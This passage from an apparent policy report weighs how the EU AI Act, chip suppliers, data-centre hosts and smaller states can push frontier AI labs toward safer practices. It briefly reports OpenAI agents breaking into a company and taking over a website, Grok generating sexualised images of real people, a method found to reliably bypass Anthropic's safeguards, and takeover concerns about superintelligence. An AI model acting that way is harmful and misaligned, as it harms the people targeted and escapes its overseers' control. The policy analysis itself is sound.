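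Labs have also offered European officials some access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic were at an earlier stage, according to KFGO. Anthropic later offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both offers came before the Commission could compel access. The companies may have been anticipating its new powers, or they may have wanted goodwill and customers.

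No leading lab can serve as a comparison, because all of them are subject to the EU's demands. Every leading American lab sells in Europe, and the Act binds Meta even though it rejected the Code. The Commission asked about changed practices in November, and publishing the answers would help show whether the law has had an effect.

### The fine and the cost of waiting

The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so for a fast-growing lab it matters when the fine is imposed. For a fine in 2026, Anthropic's maximum is 3% of its 2025 revenue, or about $138 million. The growth rates given earlier imply revenue of roughly $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will be $1.5 billion, about eleven times as large. An investigation that opened this winter would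 be unlikely to finish before 2027.

Anthropic doesn't publish its European revenue, so the table below uses an assumed EU share of a third of its foreign sales, or a ninth of its total sales. It also uses the earlier estimate of $2.7 billion for a three-month worldwide delay.

| Event | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Largest fine, on 2025 revenue | $138 million in profit |
| Largest fine, on 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion in profit |
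| Three-month delay in the EU only | $300 million in revenue |
| Three-month delay worldwide | $2.7 billion in revenue |
| A year without EU sales | $7.5 billion in revenue |

A fine comes straight out of profit, whereas a lab that loses sales can save some computing costs, so comparing the fine with the sales lost in a worldwide delay overstates the difference between them. Even so, a fine alone would probably not persuade Anthropic to delay a model worldwide. It could persuade Anthropic to delay a release in Europe if the company thought it had at least a 20 per cent chance of paying the maximum.

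That chance is almost certainly lower. When the Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, the law allowed a fine of up to about $39 billion. The power to take a model off the market is a bigger threat to a lab like Anthropic than the fine.

The balance is different for Google, because the 3 per cent maximum applies to its parent's whole turnover, including advertising. On Alphabet's 2024 revenue, the maximum fine is $10.5 billion. OpenAI's maximum on its 2025 revenue is about $390 million, but the EU could also fine it under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under that law in September, according to Euronews (2026).

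### Can Europe's rules spread?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules become worldwide practice without a treaty. A company that sells in Europe has to follow the EU's strict rules, and if making separate products for different markets is too expensive, it follows those rules everywhere.

Bradford lists five conditions for this. The market must be large, and the regulator must be able to enforce rules and willing to set strict ones. The rules must target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers in Europe. The company must also be unable or unwilling to split its production by market.

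The EU has a large market and strict rules, and its consumers can't relocate to avoid them. It is less certain that the EU has enough regulatory capacity, since it has 36 evaluators. Most of the argument is about whether labs will apply the EU's rules in other countries too. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread partly because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then saw no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. Christoph doubts that AI rules will spread the same way, because labs can meet many demands with paperwork. Schwab and colleagues report that Iradukunda, in a 2025 paper, expects signatories to apply the Code's safety measures everywhere.

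The last column of the table comparing the two laws suggests that both views are partly right. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law in December 2025, which shows how easily a lab can produce paperwork for one jurisdiction. But a lab can train a model not to help with bioweapons once for all markets, though it could still remove some of the outer filters in countries that don't require them.

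Timing can limit the effect even where a measure is hard to confine to one market. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose safeguards may require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those safeguards early enough. A lab can't cheaply redo its training after the AI Office objects to a finished model. It could sell the model in the United States and keep it out of Europe, so a rule that comes too late delays the European launch without changing the product.

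American companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU under its other laws. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information, then launched it a month later with more controls for users. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until the spring of 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. Meta has refused to license some of its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. Google modestly changed its conduct, but Meta went without those customers. These disputes were about privacy and competition, so they provide little evidence of how labs would respond to a demand for safer models.

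### What Washington has done about European rules

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission asking it to drop the draft Code. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules or taxes hurt American technology companies.

US trade pressure succeeded most clearly in Canada, over a tax on large technology companies. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025, and two days later the Canadian government said it would scrap the tax, just before the first payments were due. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had more to lose than the EU.

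The Commission has been slower to give way, although trade affects its timing. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google for a few days because its trade commissioner feared the American reaction. The day the fine was announced, Trump threatened an investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade office responded by naming European companies that might face restrictions, including Mistral, and the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including former commissioner Thierry Breton.

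Threats of retaliation didn't stop the EU from issuing either fine. They may still have made the fines smaller or delayed them, though nobody outside the Commission can easily tell. The AI Office isn't independent of trade policy, because it belongs to the same Commission that negotiates tariffs with Washington. Schelling's argument for tying one's own hands is a reason to avoid this arrangement.

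The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may anger Washington less than the fine on X did. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent both companies demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Axios reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Washington would find it harder to call the European questions an attack on American business while its own regulator is asking similar ones. But if a lab now tightened its testing, it might be reacting to the American inquiry rather than to the EU's law.

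### Leicht's case against outside leverage

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* gives the most developed argument that laws like the AI Act can't change how frontier models are made. He accepts that market rules can in principle affect how models are developed, since labs won't build a separate model for Europe. He objects mainly on political grounds, and he was writing before the Commission could enforce the Act.

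Leicht describes the Act as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and based on what people assumed about AI in 2023. The delays mostly affect rules other than those for general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 but did not change the date for general-purpose models. Uuk replies that the EU rewrote the Act during negotiations because of ChatGPT and set up institutions that can keep adapting it. Leicht grants that his criticism applies least to the safety chapter of the Code, which he considers an effective tool.

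His strongest premise is that enforcement will fail as soon as it becomes burdensome, because a lab can call on the US administration for help. The EU's record partly supports him. It postponed the methane rules when the United States and other exporters objected, and it has not yet imposed a burdensome measure on a lab under the AI Act. The Commission's fines on Google and X count against him, because it imposed them despite the threats. But those fines were for past conduct, and an order to withdraw a popular model would be a much bigger step, partly because European companies would lose access to it.

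Leicht also doubts that the EU's transparency duties add enough to SB 53 to justify the effort. He seems right about published policies. The EU's law also adds the wiki report, the right to inspect weights and fines in the hundreds of millions, but the AI Office has not publicly used the inspection right or the fines against a lab. Leicht's comparison also depends on SB 53 staying in force. If the state repealed it or Congress overrode it, the EU's duties would be worth more than they seem today.

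Leicht also thinks that rules for foreign companies work best when mid-level officials write them quietly, as with the GDPR, and that AI has become too prominent for that. But voters' worries about AI and data centres also helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress in autumn 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, and the EU hopes this will make a global agreement easier. Leicht expects even a Democratic administration to resent European control of American companies. He may be right, but an American government that wants similar rules would have less reason to punish Europe for enforcing them.

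Finally, he claims that the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European imports, and advocates in middle powers lose influence at home if they seem to put a global mission above the national interest. This argument was more persuasive when the dangers were hypothetical. OpenAI's agents have since broken into a company with customers in the EU and taken over a German-language website, so a European government can now demand better containment to protect its own citizens, without asking them to make sacrifices for the rest of the world.

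## Can states that supply or host compute attach safety conditions to it?

The EU's AI Act influences labs because they want to sell in Europe. A few states could instead attach conditions to the compute that labs need to develop their products. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make things for the chip industry that American companies can't quickly replace, and the United Arab Emirates, Norway and others offer land and electricity for data centres. Suppliers of chip-making inputs can slow the whole AI industry but can hardly target a single lab, while hosts deal with particular companies but usually have only a small share of those companies' compute. No government is known to have used either position to make a frontier lab work more safely.

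### What a cut in chip supplies would do

Chatham House notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to produce nearly all the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's. These processors need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Japanese companies make most of the photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that the machines print on.

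| Input | Main supplier | Possible replacements | How soon a cut would reach the labs | What the supplier's country would risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | none for years | a year or more for new machines, weeks to months for spare parts | ASML's American parts and its sales to leading chipmakers |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | Samsung and Intel, after a redesign of a year or more | three to six months | about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and American protection against China |
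| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Micron, an American company, for part of it | one to three months | its largest export, and American military support |
| Photoresists | several companies, Japan | a few foreign plants, after months of testing | one to six months, because stocks spoil | modest sales, but customers who may never return |

The times are rough estimates, because companies keep the size of their stocks secret.

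None of these cuts would switch off the chips a lab already has, so the lab could keep serving customers, but its computing power would stop growing. OpenAI's computing power has been doubling roughly every six months, so six months without new chips would leave the company with about half of what it had planned for.

That is a severe penalty, but a government would struggle to aim it at a single lab. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes processors for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies such as Oracle, which rent them to OpenAI. If the Dutch government wanted OpenAI to accept outside testing, it would have to block ASML's sales to TSMC and hope that the pressure reached OpenAI. That would also hurt Anthropic, Google and every phone maker that uses advanced chips.

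Under its foreign direct product rules, the US government claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, including chip-making equipment, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Netherlands could in principle adopt similar rules and restrict chips made with ASML's machines to labs that meet a safety standard. But it would need to track millions of chips through several countries, and the US government would probably forbid American companies to cooperate.

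Taiwan's position may also weaken over time. In January 2026 its government accepted a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, largely in chip production, in return for lower tariffs. As more of TSMC's output moves to Arizona, the government will have less to withhold.

### American influence over Dutch and Japanese exports

The Dutch government has repeatedly used ASML's monopoly against China, but at Washington's urging. In 2019, after American lobbying, it did not renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of more equipment. Japan's controls on 23 types of chip-making tools took effect that July, and Dutch controls on some of ASML's older machines followed in September. At the start of 2024 the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for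 machines that Chinese customers had already ordered, reportedly after another American request.

Washington could press the Dutch hard because ASML builds its EUV light sources in San Diego. In October 2023 it claimed control over certain Dutch machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later, but only by adopting much the same restrictions.

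These controls show that export licences can deny a technology to a determined buyer for years. Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025, but it had not produced a working chip by the end of that year. Using the same licences against American labs would be much harder, because the US government would oppose this and could cut off the parts ASML needs.

The United States would also suffer from such a fight, since Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona factories all rely on ASML. Brookings thinks this mutual dependence gives both sides reason for restraint, and it advises middle powers not to use their supplies as leverage. It expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers could bring American licence conditions on processors, tighter cloud contracts, tariffs on chips or pressure through defence ties.

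### Nexperia and other supply disputes

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple parts that often cost a few cents and go into nearly every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended him within days.

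On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Later that month Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. China began to allow some exports again after President Trump met President Xi. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, seven weeks after issuing it.

American influence also played some part. The day before the Dutch order, the US government had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms, a change that covered Nexperia. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's chief executive would almost certainly have to leave for the company to get an exemption. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

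The dispute showed that losing a very cheap part can stop a factory within a month. It also showed that a government can control a company's head office but not its supply if another state controls a later step in production. The Dutch government has a stronger hold over ASML because the company assembles its machines in the Netherlands, but ASML's reliance on American light sources creates a similar weakness.

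Japan tried something closer to a deliberate supply cut in July 2019, when it tightened licensing for three chip-making chemicals sold to South Korea. Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers, though Japan denied that this was the reason. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea responded by building up its own producers. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, fell by more than four-fifths within two years.

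Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to pay the labourers from a Korean fund. The Japanese government got much of what it wanted, but it took nearly four years, and the change of president explains the outcome better than a shortage of chemicals does. Japanese exporters lost customers in the meantime. A supplier that made a threat over safety would likewise give American companies a reason to pay for replacements.

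### How much compute is abroad, and who controls it

Far more countries could host a data centre than could build an EUV machine, but so far they have little frontier compute to bargain with. The EU, for example, hosted less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

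Several much larger projects are planned.

| Host | Project as announced | Who owns or runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | a 5-gigawatt campus, including 1 gigawatt for OpenAI | the Emirati company G42 builds OpenAI's part, and OpenAI and Oracle run it |
| Norway | 230 megawatts near Narvik, with about 100,000 chips | the British company Nscale, now mainly for Microsoft instead of OpenAI |
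| Britain | up to 31,000 chips for OpenAI | Nscale, though OpenAI has pulled back |
| India | about 1 gigawatt in Visakhapatnam | Google, with Indian partners |
| South Korea | sites under preliminary agreements with OpenAI | Samsung and SK companies would be partners |

The British project would have given OpenAI about 4 per cent more computing power than it had at the end of 2025. The Emirati campus is much larger. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the US government agreed to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. But Gulf sites carry a risk of attack that Nordic ones don't. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

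A host can tax the operator, inspect the building and cut the power, but it often owns neither the chips nor the models. Von Thun, in *what europe 2031 gets wrong*, expects American cloud companies to put their own government's orders ahead of European rules. Locally owned projects can also depend on the United States. Noetra, a Japanese project to train models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

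The work done abroad may also matter less for safety. Egan recommends that Washington keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offer other partners smaller amounts of compute. If it does, most foreign sites will run finished models for customers. A host would then have no direct control over how a lab trains a model or uses it internally, because that would happen in places like Texas.

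### What hosting agreements ask of labs

No known hosting agreement makes a lab's safety practices a condition of getting land or power. Most of the contracts are private, so one with such a condition could exist, but a government that had won it would probably want to announce it. In their June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Leicht told Reed that hosts had not yet secured guaranteed access to frontier models, let alone a say over how labs make them.

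Two agreements come fairly close to attaching safety conditions to compute. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, both companies promised to follow laws on security and responsible AI, under an assurance agreement drawn up with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement helped to reassure Washington about G42's past ties to China, but it did not let the Emirates set terms for a frontier lab. In July 2025 Britain signed a voluntary memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. Neither the investment nor the information sharing depended on the other. OpenAI later pulled back from its British data centre, citing energy prices and copyright law.

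Existing security terms mostly bind the host country. The United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to stop chips from reaching third parties. Leicht expects that allied companies that want access to the most restricted models will also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their connections to China.

Host countries already attach other conditions to data centres. Australia, for example, has promised faster regulatory treatment for projects that serve its national interests, such as by paying for renewable energy. A government could add a security audit to its conditions. Of the possible safety conditions, an audit suits hosting best because inspectors can enter the building and check how the operator protects the model weights, although they would be checking only the copy held there.

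Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that provide the infrastructure to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations labs must carry out, but they give no example of a host that has gained one. Their argument is still plausible for a country where a lab trains its models, because a government can more easily regulate a company with billions of dollars of equipment in the country than one that serves its users from abroad.

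### What a faster data centre is worth

Speed is the strongest thing a host can offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life. In their model, a year's delay costs the owner $543 million, more than the $441 million cost of a doubling in electricity prices. Getting a large project running takes about 22 months in the Emirates, about 24 months in the United States, and two to three years in most other countries. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take up to seven years in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands.

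These figures give a rough ceiling on what a host could demand. A three-month delay costs $178 million, so the Emirates' two-month advantage is worth around $120 million for each 100 megawatts, or $1.2 billion for a gigawatt. A company choosing between the two countries might accept a reporting duty that cost $50 million to build in the Emirates, but it would not accept a condition that cost $3 billion.

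Local opposition in the United States could raise that ceiling considerably. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would rank fifth in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A gigawatt site that opened a year earlier than the American alternative would then be worth about $5.4 billion more to its owner. But Finland would have to compete with Canada, so it could demand only as much as its advantage over the next-best host was worth. Much of the gain would also go to the cloud company, which would have to pass the safety condition on to the lab.

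States currently compete to host data centres by offering financial incentives. India gives operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a 100-megawatt site. A government offering such incentives is poorly placed to add demands, unless it makes the tax break conditional on meeting safety requirements.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Under Leicht's "compute-for-access" proposal, a country would host compute in order to secure a supply of frontier models. It would offer roughly a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. In return, a lab such as Anthropic would promise in writing to offer any model it sells in the United States in the host country too, on the same commercial terms.

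He would rather make these deals with labs than with the US government, because the government can reopen a deal over an unrelated issue. In December 2025, it brought food safety standards into talks with Britain on a technology agreement. A lab that had promised access and depended on a foreign data centre would have its own reason to lobby against export restrictions.

Reed doubted that lobbying would help in a real security dispute. He cited a Wired report that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company, had helped provoke the June 2026 export order. Leicht replied that the order did not breach equal access, because Americans had lost Fable too. That reply is weak because the order covered only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart, Americans could have kept Fable while foreigners lost it, which is the unequal access that Leicht wants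 to insure against.

A compute-for-access deal contains no safety condition, and it might make one harder to get. A government that has bargained to get a new model on the same day as Americans will find it awkward to delay the model for testing. Its bargaining power is also limited. If its site is worth an extra $1.2 billion to the companies involved, every concession it wins on access leaves it less to trade for outside testing or better security.

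Chatham House similarly advises countries with specialised industries to trade what they make for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute. The investor Judith Dada gives similar advice, and guywj reports in *The Future’s Not Set* that she proposed combining Dutch machines, Korean memory and Norwegian energy in a single negotiating position. The proposals are mostly about access because a cut-off would harm a country immediately, and ministers can easily explain to voters why they want to prevent one.

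### Forethought's plan

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, proposes a more confrontational plan. The group assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that other countries could then lose nearly all their economic and military power. In the first stage, middle powers would try to stay useful and hard to abandon. They would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and keep supplying chips, but only as long as the United States gave them access to frontier models.

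If the United States refused, its allies would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. Later, the allies might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

The plan's second stage addresses safety more directly. If the United States seemed likely to dominate the world, middle powers would demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. They would also want any superintelligence to refuse orders to crush other countries. Before then, they could press for transparency about the instructions that govern AI systems used by the American government.

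The threat to supply China would be hard to believe. Taiwan could hardly strengthen the country it most fears, and the Netherlands would lose American parts and perhaps American military protection. Carrying out the threat might also make AI more dangerous by giving more compute to labs that middle powers can influence even less. The final demand is also extremely hard to verify. Forethought compares it to judging who would win a civil war, because inspectors would have to know whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI system that was supposed to refuse.

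It seems more practical for a supplier state to ask for information about testing or security in an ordinary investment or trade agreement than to threaten a cut-off. The state would probably get less this way, but the United States would have less reason to retaliate.

### Can a host make its leverage last?

Leicht himself was sceptical about hosting in 2025. In *Datacenter Delusions*, he compared would-be hosts with oil exporters and put a major oil power's share of world production at around 5 per cent. He thought the Emirates might reach 5 to 10 per cent of global compute. The EU's planned large sites and France's projects would together provide perhaps 2 per cent in early 2027. Most other countries were planning sites too small to influence prices and too expensive to compete with the Gulf.

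Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that even a single-digit share could matter if a host could credibly threaten to take it offline, because nobody can stockpile computing time. The current compute shortage strengthens their argument. If a host withdrew 5 per cent of Anthropic's compute and revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $3.4 billion a year, more than its assumed $2.3 billion in revenue from a fairly large foreign market. It would lose less if it cut back on research instead of turning customers away.

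A host's threat is also easier to believe than most threats over market access, such as a ban on sales, because the host's own hospitals could go on using Anthropic's models from data centres elsewhere. The host would lose tax revenue and future investment, but it would keep access to the models unless Anthropic or the US government retaliated.

Labs can respond to a host's conditions by moving their work. If they have spare chips elsewhere, they can redirect customers' requests within minutes. They have few spare chips during a shortage, so the host can disrupt them most when they most want its site. Economists have long noticed that bargaining power in mining shifts from the foreign company to the government once the mine is dug. The host of a data centre gains less from a similar shift, because chips make up most of the cost and their owner can eventually ship them out. The chips also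 age within a few years, and the host needs the company and the US government to replace them.

The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks such deals would trap the host. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she criticizes Leicht's later proposal to combine American models with European factories, arguing that whoever controls the models and the machines they run on will take most of the profit. She adds in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that once a factory depends on one company's model it has no alternative, and that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. She compares this with European businesses that built themselves around American search engines and app stores and then had to accept worse terms.

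Her argument is strongest against letting a lab become essential to a country's industry in return for a promise. It is weaker against hosting alone, since Norway can rent out land and electricity without running its factories on the tenant's models. It also gives governments a reason to ask for things they can use immediately, such as outside testing before a site opens. That is more valuable than a promise to cooperate ten years later, when the country may depend too heavily on the lab to complain.

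### Pax Silica

The US government has its own plan for allied chip suppliers and hosts. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the minerals, chips, energy and data centres behind AI. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes the basic offer as access to American AI in exchange for allied manufacturing and minerals. That is close to the bargain many middle powers want, but Washington runs the group and sets its priorities.

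Those priorities leave little room for conditions on labs. At a summit in June 2026, the US government presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity that favoured growth over restrictions and announced that the Netherlands and Germany had joined Pax Silica, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The EU joined later that month, after France initially objected. Japan and South Korea were already members, so most of the important suppliers of chip-making inputs now belong.

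Washington may treat membership of Pax Silica as exclusive. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that countries would have to choose between the American group and China's. A draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that signed the June declaration says that joining Pax Silica rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica.

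Brookings points out that the draft letter never names China, so the same words could apply to an independent effort by middle powers. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea agreed to sell chip-making inputs only for use by labs that accepted outside testing, Washington could call that a conflicting initiative and threaten to exclude them. But the letter is weak evidence of settled policy, because it is undated and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

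The group's practical benefits are also uncertain. Ten countries, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the Emirates, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, where a government could bring up the protection of model weights without seeming to oppose American policy. The State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but it is unclear how much it has spent.

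## What can smaller markets achieve, alone or together?

Most middle powers have neither a market as large as the EU's nor a monopoly on something the labs need. So far they have mostly published guidance. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for every rule on general-purpose AI over about seven weeks in summer 2026. They read the original laws, codes, strategies and bills, recorded each provision on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting, and asked outside experts to check the results.

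The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, though two of these, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

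Governments recommend testing much more often than they require it. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing and verification, of which six are binding and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require developers to evaluate their models, as EU law does, but none has passed.

The survey covers what governments wrote, with little on how companies responded. It leaves out defence and national security, and its categories come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more thorough. A rule's legal status can also understate the pressure on companies to follow it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan has no binding provisions, yet its 2026 procurement guideline makes suppliers pass checks before the government uses their generative AI, and again after a major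 update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants banks to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year, and banks that don't could lose their licences.

Other small states could copy these methods, since a country loses little by turning down one supplier. But such conditions cover only what the supplier sells to that ministry or bank, and when a cloud company resells a lab's model, the lab may leave it to that company to answer the questions.

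### South Korea's law

South Korea has come closest to the EU's rules. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only to state-of-the-art models that are capable of serious effects and were trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

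Schwab and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about this law. They say in their summary that there is no binding duty to evaluate outside the EU, but in their detailed count they include the Korean law's Article 30 among the binding testing provisions that apply to developers. Under that article, companies must try to get "high-impact" systems, such as those for medicine or hiring, certified before release. A company can hardly breach a duty to try, so the summary seems more accurate. The duty to assess risks is firmer, but the Act doesn't require a particular test.

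The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, which Anthropic earned roughly every ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach, but a company that ignores the order faces only the same fine. The government also promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. South Korea committed in a November 2025 trade statement with the United States not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules, and Washington could cite that commitment if the ministry acted mainly against American labs.

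Labs will probably comply with South Korea's requirements, because a company that has written a risk assessment for the EU's AI Office can send much the same document to the Korean government. The government gains some information, but the lab has little reason to do anything else differently.

### Blocking ChatGPT and Grok

A few countries have gone further and briefly shut out an AI product. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT made false statements about people. On 12 April it published a list of demands for OpenAI to meet by 30 April. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after four weeks.

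OpenAI added an age check, explained how it used personal data and gave Europeans a form to opt out of having that data used in training. It also gave users worldwide a setting that kept their chats out of training. These changes slightly affected development by altering the data available for later models, but OpenAI didn't retrain its existing model. It told the authority that correcting false statements about people was technically impossible at the time, and the authority settled for letting people ask for deletion.

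OpenAI probably moved so fast because it was worried more about the rest of the EU than about Italy alone. When the Italian authority fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period, which would put that revenue below €1 million, too little to explain its speed. But Italy was enforcing the GDPR, which applies in every member state, and on 13 April 2023 the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. A small market has more influence if others are likely to follow it.

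The Italian authority got less from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, so the authority ordered a block. South Korea's privacy regulator did better: DeepSeek suspended new downloads there that February, changed its privacy policy and returned to the app stores in late April.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. Indonesia blocked Grok over these images on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day and the Philippines within a week. All three wanted effective safeguards before restoring access.

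On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction on editing applied to all users, but X stopped Grok from generating such pictures from scratch only in countries where they were illegal. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks later that month. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X made written commitments.

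The three governments deserve only part of the credit. X had limited the tool to paying users the day before Indonesia acted. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general opened another on the day X announced its changes. The changes didn't fully work, and Reuters reporters could still often get sexualised pictures of people who had not consented.

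Nearly all the companies' changes were to filters, settings or notices around a finished model. There is no sign that xAI trained or tested its models differently because of Indonesia, and the country-by-country restriction shows how easily a company can limit some safeguards to particular markets. The blocks got quick results because anyone with an account could see the harm and fixing it cost X little. A government worried about how a lab protects its model weights would have no such visible evidence to show the public.

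### How Britain gets models to test

Britain's AI Security Institute has seen more of the labs' unreleased work than any of these regulators, without threatening anyone. The government founded it in 2023 with £100 million. It hired researchers from leading labs and works with the security services, so it knows things about weapons and hacking that a company can't easily find out alone. A lab that gives the institute an unreleased model gets a free expert search for flaws, so it may benefit from this safety condition, while most others are a burden.

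The institute's findings have led companies to change their safeguards. In 2025 it found a method that reliably got past Anthropic's safeguards, and the company restructured them. It also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed some of those weaknesses. These accounts come from the companies, which are more likely to publicise a flaw once they have repaired it. The repairs were mostly to safeguards around the models rather than to the models themselves, but they protected users in every country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the institute had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models this year, to look for vulnerabilities before the models reached critical infrastructure.

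But Schwab and colleagues note that the institute has no statutory mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit and can't require changes whatever it finds. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the institute access only afterwards. Independent evaluators elsewhere say access is inconsistent and lasts days, not weeks. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates models, and only the EU's can act on what it finds.

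The institute also influences its own government. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). It is useful to have a government body outside the United States that knows enough to warn about labs' internal use of models, even if some of its evidence was public. The warning did not oblige any lab to change its practices.

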